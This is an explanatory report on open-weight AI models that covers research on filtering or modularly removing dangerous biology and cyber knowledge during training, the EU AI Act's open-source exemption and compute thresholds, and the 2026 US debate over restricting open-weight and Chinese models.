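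Even with a twentyfold improvement, 2 million tokens is only about 1.5 million words, or fifteen long books. It is also far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Much of that gap is probably due to how the models were tested, since Glarou and Jaggi stopped when their model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues asked theirs questions. The ratios within each experiment are therefore more informative than a comparison of token counts between them.

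### Which developers filter

Some developers of large open-weight models have reported filtering their training data. OpenAI halved some of the biology-related data for gpt-oss but saw no difference in the scores. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that results depend on how the developer builds the filter. The scores may not have changed because the model could still learn from the remaining half, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything they could identify.

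Meta also filtered the training data for Muse Spark, but after its own tests it still could not rule out high risk in chemistry and biology. Maiwald and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma as models trained on filtered data.

These reports are hard to compare. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none explained precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. A developer could publish those details without publishing the dangerous documents.

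### Moving knowledge into removable parts

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model don't necessarily specialise by subject, so a developer can't remove knowledge of viruses just by deleting one expert. Researchers have instead tried to confine knowledge of a subject to chosen parts of a model.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the basic method. Each training example normally adjusts all the weights that helped process it. With gradient routing, examples on a chosen subject can adjust only a designated part of the model, which the developer deletes after training.

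In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined this into selective gradient masking and tested it on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. After they deleted these parts, retraining the model to recover its biology knowledge took 92 million tokens, the same as after strict filtering and compared with 13 million after RMU. The method slowed general learning by about 6 per cent.

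The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. In a test with English and Spanish stories, the team left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. Outside the part reserved for Spanish, the model learned only as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would from about 1 million. Once a part has specialised in a subject, even unlabelled text on that subject mostly adjusts that part.

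In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues gave models separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Across models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data. A developer could train one model, give vetted users the full version and publish a version without the modules. Producing five versions by filtering would have taken five training runs.

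No router chooses among these modules, so they are not experts in the usual sense. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a true mixture-of-experts model with up to 37 billion total parameters, 20 billion of them active. Different organisations train its experts on their own private data, and users can leave out any expert without retraining the rest. The design is meant to let data owners withdraw their material. Leaving out an expert should also remove much of what the model learned only from that owner's data, but the project was not designed to test this against an attacker.

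### A test on existing mixture-of-experts models

All these methods require training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move knowledge out of models that had already learned it, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They added eight new experts to each layer, copied from the experts that text on the dangerous subject used more than general text did.
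2. They trained the model so that dangerous text changed only the new experts, while general text had to manage with the old ones.
3. They trained the router to send the dangerous subject to the new experts.
4. They deleted the new experts and applied a light version of RMU to what was left.

Deleting the experts lowered Qwen's score on WMDP-Bio from 83.2 to 62.9 per cent, and the clean-up then lowered it to 32.4 per cent, not far above chance. After both steps, its score on a broad academic test had fallen from 82.4 to 77.2, with most of the loss in biology and health.

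Jin and colleagues then gave several versions 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction training, with the life sciences left out.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| Clean-up only | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| New experts deleted, then trained | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| Trained with the new experts in place, then deleted | 32.4% | 42.8% |

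The last row is the paper's main result, but only the developer can train the model that way, because the public never receives the deleted experts. The third row applies to someone who downloads the model and adapts it. In that case, harmless training restored about 60 per cent of what the method had removed. That is better than unlearning alone but much worse than *Deep Ignorance*, in which unrelated training restored nothing. The main experiments included no deliberate retraining on biology, which would presumably restore more.

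### The gap in scale

These experiments all used models far smaller than the ones in this debate. Mistral Large 4 has 1 trillion total parameters, about 145 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models and 29 times as many as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

| Experiment | Largest model | Knowledge removed | Mixture-of-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology relevant to weapons | No |
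| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | No |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | No |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | No |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | No |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Four subjects, including virology | No |
| Jin and colleagues | 35 billion | Biology or cybersecurity | Yes |

Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that filtering made a bigger difference in larger models, which gives some reason for optimism. Filtering should also take a smaller share of training computation as models grow, because a classifier takes the same time to read a document whatever the size of the model being trained. At the rate in *Deep Ignorance*, filtering would take roughly 0.1 per cent of the training computation for a model with 52 billion active parameters.

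However, larger models also learn more from each example, so they could pick up more from the few documents a filter misses. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether a model can work out dangerous facts from harmless text. A developer may not discover that a filter is faulty until the end of a training run that lasts months. Roland and colleagues don't know how later instruction training would affect the separation between their modules.

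### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why it can remove specialist biology but does little against abusive language, which a model can produce without any particular facts. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole field of science protects more durably than removing a narrow topic within it.

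That creates a difficult choice even in biology, because a wider filter removes more useful knowledge. Jin and colleagues also tested Intern-S2. The version with deleted experts scored 68 per cent on biology and health subjects, while the version with only the clean-up scored 86 per cent. A vaccine laboratory might find such a model useless and have to ask the developer for the full version.

In cybersecurity, the harmful and useful skills overlap much more. Finding a flaw in a program and repairing it both require understanding code. A developer could remove articles about famous attacks, but removing enough programming text to prevent hacking would ruin the model for customers who use it to write software. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit such closely connected abilities.

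Jin and colleagues reduced Qwen's score on WMDP-Cyber from 57.6 to 28.2 per cent and its general score by less than two points. This does not necessarily contradict the point above, because WMDP-Cyber consists of multiple-choice questions about security. A model that can no longer answer them correctly may still be able to read a program, notice a mistake and try an attack, which Jin and colleagues did not test.

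Models can also learn to hack without the documents that were filtered out. Software can check whether an attack has worked, so a developer can train a model by trial and error, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Checking a biological procedure usually takes a laboratory and days or weeks, so this kind of training is much slower and an attacker is more dependent on written knowledge.

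## The European Union's AI Act and open-weight models

Any company that offers a large AI model in the European Union has duties under the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act lifts some of these duties for free and open-source models, but not for models that pose "systemic risk". Models usually fall into this category because their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, exceeds a very high threshold. Training a mixture-of-experts model takes far fewer operations than training a dense model of the same total size, so some of the strongest open-weight models may fall below the threshold.

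### Duties for general-purpose models

The rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules through its AI Office. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) roughly define a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Mistral Large 3 would have passed that compute threshold after about 0.4 trillion tokens of training, so the rules clearly cover models of its size.

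A developer's duties don't depend on where it is based. Uploading weights for download in the EU or opening an interface to the model there counts as putting the model on the market. Mistral therefore put Large 4 on the market when it released the preview on 6 October 2026, three weeks before it published the weights. If Z.AI uploads a model to Hugging Face, Z.AI rather than Hugging Face is responsible for it under the Act.

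Article 53 of the AI Act lists most of the basic duties for developers and exempts open-source developers from some of them.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk, whatever its licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
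| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for systemic risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The exemption is based on the idea that a developer who publishes a model has already made much of the relevant information public. But weights reveal little about the training data, so the two duties about data remain, as Recital 104 explains. The recital adds that openness alone is not enough to exempt a model with systemic risk. This makes sense because publishing a dangerous model helps outsiders examine it but doesn't make it less dangerous, and it lets people run the model without the safeguards on the developer's hosted service.

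Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* describes a separate exemption for open-source AI systems, the finished products built with models. The exemption doesn't apply to high-risk products, so a company that builds one on Large 3 must follow the high-risk rules even though the model's licence is permissive.

### Which licences qualify

To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it without paying. The developer must also publish the weights, a description of the architecture, and information on how to use the model, including its abilities and limits.

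Apache 2.0, the licence of Large 3 and gpt-oss, passes this test because it grants all four rights. Under the guidelines, a licence may still require credit for the original developer. Mistral can also sell hosting and support for Large 3 without losing the exemption, as long as customers can use the model without buying either.

A licence with a revenue limit does not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption. The guidelines exclude licences that require a further agreement once a product exceeds a certain number of users. They also treat a model as a paid product if it is free for some users but costs money above a certain scale. Devstral 2's limit of $20 million in monthly revenue is based on a company's income rather than its number of users, but it has the same effect. The revenue limits for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open disqualify them for the same reason.

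Large 4 has no revenue gate, but companies that sell access to it need a separate licence from Mistral. The guidelines list separate commercial licences for specific uses among the terms that disqualify a model from the exemption. By changing its licence, Mistral seems to have given up the exemption it could claim for Large 3, provided Large 3 poses no systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the guidelines do set out how the Commission intends to enforce it.

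The Act requires less than the Open Source Initiative does, because a developer can qualify without publishing training code or detailed information about the data. inno3's *Open source and AI* criticises the definition as minimalist because it doesn't ensure that anyone could reproduce the model. The guidelines also allow proportionate limits on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, so a developer could forbid the use of its model for weapons work and still qualify.

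inno3 also calls the exemption largely formal, because the copyright and data duties survive it. For a European company that already documents its models for customers, it probably saves little work. It is worth more to a small foreign laboratory that would otherwise have to appoint a representative in the EU.

### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

Under the Act, a systemic risk is one that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely, with serious effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or the EU market. Article 51 presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. For a mixture-of-experts model, the usual estimate is

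training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter, two to process the token and four to work out how to correct the parameter. The guidelines give this formula for dense models, using total parameters instead of active ones. But their general rule is to multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, and experts that don't run add almost no operations.

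With 41 billion active parameters, Large 3 needs 6 × 41 billion = 246 billion operations per token, so it would reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 41 trillion tokens. A dense model with the same 675 billion total parameters would need 4.05 trillion operations per token and would reach the threshold after about 2.5 trillion.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ operations | Tokens needed if every parameter were active |
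|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion | 327 trillion | 14 trillion |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 billion | 42 trillion | 2.2 trillion |
| Mistral Large 3 | 41 billion | 41 trillion | 2.5 trillion |
| Muse Spark Open | 42 billion | 40 trillion | 2.0 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4 | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 1.7 trillion |

Using the higher figure of 52 billion active parameters for Large 4 would lower its result to 32 trillion tokens. That difference is well within the 30 per cent error the Commission accepts in developers' estimates.

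Mistral does not appear to have published how many tokens it used for either model. The guidelines offer a second method for cases where the hardware is known:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of training × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved

Large 4 trained for two months on 3,800 chips, or about 20 billion chip-seconds. To reach 10²⁵ operations, each chip would have had to average 500 trillion operations per second. That is a fifth of the roughly 2,500 trillion at which Nvidia rates its Blackwell data-centre chips at 16-bit precision. The Commission's worked examples assume chips run at half their rated speed, which would give 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Reaching that total would have taken about 84 trillion tokens, a very large amount of text for one model, so the true total was probably lower. Large 4 may well have crossed the 10²⁵ threshold, but this can't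 be confirmed without Mistral's records.

The same method puts gpt-oss-120b below the threshold. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which have a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second in the Commission's examples. Even at full speed, the chips would have performed only 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI would have to add any computation used to generate private training data, but otherwise the model appears to qualify for the exemption.

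### Capable models below the threshold

DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion total parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, on a similar amount of text and used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, more than eleven times as many. On compute alone, the Act would presume systemic risk for Llama 3.1 but not for DeepSeek V3, even though DeepSeek V3 did better on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported.

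The guidelines also exclude some of the computation behind a model. A developer that trains a model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation, doesn't have to count the computation that went into the larger model. Developers can leave out failed experiments that taught their staff how to train more efficiently.

The total number of training operations also doesn't reflect what a developer trained the model to do, since training on poetry can use as many operations as training on security tasks. Z.AI more than doubled its model's score on ExploitBench by training the base model of GLM-5.2 further on programming and security tasks.

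The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect measure. The main advantage of using compute is that developers can estimate it before training, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. It is therefore useful for identifying potentially dangerous models early, but it is a poor basis for a final judgement of how dangerous a model is.

The Act therefore allows the Commission to consider factors other than compute. Under Article 52, it can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the amount of training data, test results and the number of registered users. The parameter count includes a sparse model's inactive parameters, so a trillion-parameter model still counts as large even if it uses few of them at a time. The number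 of registered users is less useful for assessing open-weight models, because people can download and share the files without registering with the developer.

Timing is a more serious problem. Developers have to notify the Commission only when they know a model will cross the compute threshold, so the Commission might first hear of a capable sparse model below it on the day the developer publishes the weights. It could still designate the model and require more testing, but people would already have copies. Staged release gives the Commission a chance to act before the weights are public. Z.AI's two weeks and Mistral's three would have been enough to begin an inquiry, though probably not to finish one.

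### How a developer can contest the classification

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. Companies plan their computing in advance, so they often have to notify the Commission before training starts. When it notifies the Commission, a developer can argue that its model is an exception, for example because its abilities don't match those of the most advanced models. It must follow the systemic-risk rules while the Commission decides.

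If Large 4 did cross the threshold, Mistral would have a serious argument for leaving it out of the class, since its Intelligence Index score at release was less than half that of Google's closed Gemini 4 Carbon. Mistral could not rely on the model's high refusal rate, because safeguards are not a valid reason for exclusion under the guidelines.

This test suits closed models better than open-weight ones. The Commission says "most advanced" does not mean a fixed level of ability, so the standard rises as the best models improve. An open-weight model could fall below that standard while remaining as useful to an attacker as it was a year earlier, with no hosted safeguards. The Commission can still designate the model under the annex, but it would have to make the case itself.

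### Duties that are hard to meet after publication

The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce its risks. The developer must also record and report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. These rules don't forbid publishing the weights, but they apply throughout the model's lifecycle, which under the guidelines extends from the main training run through the model's use.

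Testing is the easiest of these duties to combine with releasing the weights. A developer can do most of the testing before release, including worst-case fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI used for gpt-oss, and outsiders can continue testing with the published files. The guidelines treat later versions that the developer builds on the same base model as the same model. If GLM-5.2 were in the systemic-risk class, Z.AI would therefore have had to reassess the risks as it trained GLM-5.3.

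Reducing risks is much harder once the weights are public, because the developer can't correct existing copies. It is also unclear when the developer's duties end, since people may keep using the weights for years after it retires the hosted version.

The developer may never receive the information it needs for incident reporting, because it has no records from private copies. It could set up a reporting address and ask commercial hosts to pass on reports, but it would still miss incidents that users want to hide.

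Releasing a model's weights also changes the developer's security duty. Before release, an intruder who steals the weights can bypass every hosted safeguard, and the AI Office counts such a theft as a serious incident. After release, those weights are no longer secret, but the developer still has to protect unpublished versions, such as the less moderated Large 4 that Mistral gave to selected testers.

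The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An order would stop a hosted service and might lead European companies to give up a downloaded model, but it can't remove copies from the computers of people who ignore it. The Commission can therefore intervene most usefully in open-weight models before a developer publishes the weights.

### When somebody else changes the model

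A company that modifies a published model can become responsible for the new version. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third as much compute as the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

Someone can remove a model's safeguards with far less compute than the test requires. OpenAI imagined an attacker with $1 million, which buys 500,000 hours on an H100 at $2 per hour. At half the chip's top speed, that amounts to about 9 × 10²³ operations, roughly a quarter of the threshold.

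The test is only a guide to whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore treat someone who publishes a version without refusals as responsible for it, but responsibility will more often stay with the original developer. The Commission transfers responsibility after a very large modification because the original developer couldn't have foreseen the effect on risk. Developers can foresee that people will remove refusals, so a risk assessment that covers only the unmodified model would be hard to defend.

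### The Code of Practice and who signed it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk. Its signatories write a safety framework and assess four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

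The chapter addresses some of the problems of open weights. Developers must take their release plans into account, and their safeguards must withstand attacks that include fine-tuning. Few trained refusals could meet that standard today. The commitment to secure the weights ends when the developer publishes them. It also doesn't apply to a closed model that is less capable than a publicly downloadable one, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

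Other commitments concern how a company is run. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains one that requires developers to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking it. The people responsible need enough staff, money, information and computing power. Developers of open-weight models can meet these commitments as easily as developers of closed models, because the commitments concern decisions made inside the company before a release.

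Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and the first list of signatories also included Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety chapter. No Chinese developer was on the list, although Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models.

Signing has practical advantages. The Commission focuses on whether a signatory follows the Code, and may reduce a fine for a company that has done so. OpenAI presented its signature as part of a commitment to providing secure models in Europe. A year later, it set out how its safety and security work matched the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Mistral sells to European banks and governments, so having an accepted way to show compliance probably also helps it win customers.

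Meta refused to sign the Code, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that month. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. His claim that it goes beyond the Act has some basis, since the Act doesn't prescribe the Code's detailed arrangements for company management. But the Act does require developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a company that doesn't follow the Code can propose another way to do this.

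Meta must still comply with the law even though it refused to sign the Code. Under the guidelines, a company that hasn't signed is expected to explain how its own measures achieve compliance, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information. Meta also can't rely on the open-source exemption for Muse Spark Open because of the model's licence.

### Enforcement since August 2026

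The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before the duties took effect, such as DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after the duties took effect, so the later deadline does not apply to it.

The European Commission can now demand information, test models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and take a model off the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission says it prefers to begin with technical discussions and to use these powers when discussions aren't enough.

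The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, did not change this part of the timetable. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the law postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and added new bans on certain sexual content. The official text shows no changes to the articles on the open-source exemption, the compute threshold or designation.

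The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not say which developers received the safety questions, and Mistral and Meta did not immediately respond to Euractiv.

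A developer that has published its weights would answer these questions very differently from one that hosts its model. Publishing the weights gives outside testers almost complete access, but the developer can monitor only the users of its own service. Theft is a concern only before publication. If the Commission expected the same answers from both, it would overlook either the loss of monitoring or what outsiders can learn from the weights.

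It is unclear whether Mistral, Meta or any other developer has notified the Commission of an open-weight model with systemic risk, or whether the Commission has designated one. Developers don't have to publish their notifications. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets. An up-to-date list would show customers which open-weight models are subject to the full set of duties.

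### Disputes over the law

In July 2025, shortly before Mistral signed the Code, Mensch joined the heads of Airbus and other large European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the rules. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules would hold back European AI. The complaint is fair about the rules' boundaries, because a developer of a sparse model may not know in advance whether the Commission will designate the model. Preparing for duties that may never apply costs a small company proportionately more.

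Liesenfeld, who had criticised Large 3 for its undocumented training data, wants more openness. He thinks Europe needs data that developers can use for AI more than it needs further open-weight models. The Act requires only a summary of the training data, not the data themselves, and Euractiv found that many developers had supplied only brief summaries or none.

Safety organisations worry more about weak enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The organisations want the Commission to follow its requests for information with tests, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also want it to verify developers' claims about compute and test results, because the strictest duties depend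 on those claims.

Open weights make some of that checking easier. Anyone with the files for Large 4 can count its parameters, see how many are active and repeat its tests. But the files don't show how many tokens Mistral trained it on, which determines whether the model is above the threshold. To check the token count, the Commission would need Mistral's training records.

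## The American debate over restricting open-weight models in 2026

In July 2024 the US Commerce Department advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to publish weights.

Moonshot AI reopened the debate over restricting open-weight models when it announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model rattled Silicon Valley because it nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Politicians and companies then argued over whether Americans should use Chinese models and whether anyone should publish a model that could do serious harm.

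### The measures officials weighed

*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a summary of an Axios report, lists four measures that officials had already considered:

- The Commerce Department could put Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which restricts trade with foreign organisations.
- Security agencies could warn businesses about the risks of Chinese models.
- The president could order American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee their security and accept liability if someone later compromised them.
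- The Commerce Department could use its powers over supply chains against Chinese open-weight models.

These plans had stalled because some officials feared holding back innovation, but several of those officials had left by July. The administration now leaned towards discouraging Chinese models gradually, through government purchasing rules, threats of listing and public warnings. One source called this "slower and more durable" than a ban.

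The Entity List mainly restricts what Americans may supply to a company, not what they may download from it. The Commerce Department listed Z.AI, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025, yet Hugging Face distributed the company's GLM-5.2 in 2026 and used it to investigate a breach of its own systems. Listing Moonshot could slow its next model by making American chips harder to get, but it wouldn't remove Kimi K3 from American computers.

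Officials also accused Moonshot of distilling American models. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said the government had evidence of this, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. China denied that its developers had used distillation unfairly and threatened to retaliate. The accusation concerns how Moonshot made its model, so it would apply equally to a closed one. But advocates quoted in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) fear that if officials treat distillation as theft, they may also restrict open-weight models that developers built independently.

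On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese companies to the Entity List. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October it had not listed any over distillation. Meanwhile, Anthropic had introduced technical defences that it said cut the reasoning text available for distillation by 90 to 99 per cent. David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House from outside, suggested that such defences made government action less necessary.

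### The industry letter

On 24 July, technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter available on Microsoft's website. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Mistral, and eventually numbered more than 230, according to *Responsibility follows control*, a blog post in favour of open weights. The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they opposed a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions".

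Most of the signatories had money at stake. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, led the campaign and arranged to meet Senator Mark Warner, who had called for mandatory safety tests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Zhou reports that the company has invested about $800 million in Reflection, the American open-weight developer. Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out the computers that many customers use to run open-weight models. Many smaller signatories build products on models they get for free. Harry Godfrey, whose Little Tech Association represents nearly 200 start-ups, said a ban would be an "existential threat" to hundreds of companies.

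OpenAI's signature was more surprising because Axios had reported two days earlier that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" but showed that the United States needed a national framework for testing new models quickly. OpenAI's signature and its warnings are compatible if it wants to allow most open-weight models and restrict the most dangerous, but it had not explained how its framework would work.

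### What Anthropic asked for instead

Anthropic did not sign. Sacks and others accused it of lobbying against open-weight competitors, and on 27 July Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous abilities were a public good. He also argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the criminals misusing them.

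Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for war or repression, which it could do without publishing them. He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

All three proposals would probably help Anthropic. Its Chinese competitors would progress more slowly with fewer chips and less distillation, and a large company can afford tests more easily than a small one. But Amodei rejected a ban on American businesses using Chinese models, the measure that would have protected Anthropic most directly. His interest is therefore a good reason to examine the proposals carefully, but it doesn't justify assuming he is insincere.

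His denial is accurate with respect to a ban on all open-weight models. However, BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI* (2026) reports that in June he wanted governments to be able to block models that fail safety audits. A closed model could pass with the help of filters and monitoring, but an open-weight model would have to rely on its built-in safeguards, most of which attackers can remove cheaply. Mandatory tests might therefore prevent developers from releasing the weights of any model above some level of ability, even under a law that never mentions open weights.

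Amodei says testing should settle whether open-weight models are riskier, and he mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separate modules as a possible way to make them safer. As *Responsibility follows control* explains, the two sides still disagree about when a risk justifies restricting a release and whether restrictions would make people safer or mainly give the largest companies more power.

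In August, Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American office that issues driving licences (Fortune, 2026).

### Open-weight models left out of federal testing

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that set up a voluntary review of advanced models. The government can access a model in the 30 days before its release, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua. On 4 August the White House explained the details to leading companies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the review covers the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic but not open-weight ones. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) gives the same account. Both reports rely on unnamed sources because the White House had not published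 the framework.

Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models were still less capable than the best American ones. That would explain the choice if the aim was to test only the most capable models. But testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for an equally capable closed one, because released weights cannot be recalled. Ten days after the meeting, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, which came close to Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview at exploiting known flaws.

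Open-weight models' exemption from the voluntary US federal review mattered more for Meta's Muse Spark Open than for Z.AI, which the review would not have stopped. But the review concentrates on hacking, so even if it had covered Meta's model, it might have missed the chemical and biological risks that Meta had been unable to rule out in earlier versions. Xinhua reports that open-weight models could still come under review if their abilities increase sharply.

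The government still tested some open-weight models, but CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 only after the weights were released.

Others proposed broader systems. Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would vet models with advice from industry, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed something similar. *Beyond the Binary* had suggested in February that developers release models in tiers, with more openness for models they can show are safe. Under a tiered system, the government could leave small models alone and still examine a trillion-parameter model before its release.

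### Procurement limits and bills

Congress has gone furthest in restricting the government's own use of AI. Section 1532 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 bars the Pentagon from using or buying AI from DeepSeek, its owner High Flyer, or companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The legal text, which the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces, also covers any company in which High Flyer holds at least 20 per cent. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) adds that contractors may not use these tools either. The defence secretary can make exceptions for purposes such as research.

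On 1 October 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would extend a similar ban to the whole federal government. Zhou explains that the bill would also cover software built on a banned model, with exceptions for security research, law enforcement and national security. Lawmakers from both parties had already tried to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies, as SecurityWeek reported in *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*.

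The Senate's version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill names ten Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI. The Pentagon ban already covers companies based in China, so the names seem to add little. More importantly, the bill would extend the ban to "derivative models", which developers make by fine-tuning, distilling, compressing or merging a banned model. An American company that adapts Kimi K3 for military logistics could therefore lose the Pentagon as a customer.

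Inspectors could often recognise a fine-tuned copy by comparing its weights with the original's. Distillation is harder to prove, because a model trained on Kimi K3's answers has weights of its own. Contractors might have to keep records of all their training data to show they had complied.

By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A new House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December. Congress had not yet passed that text, so the ban on derivative models was still a proposal.

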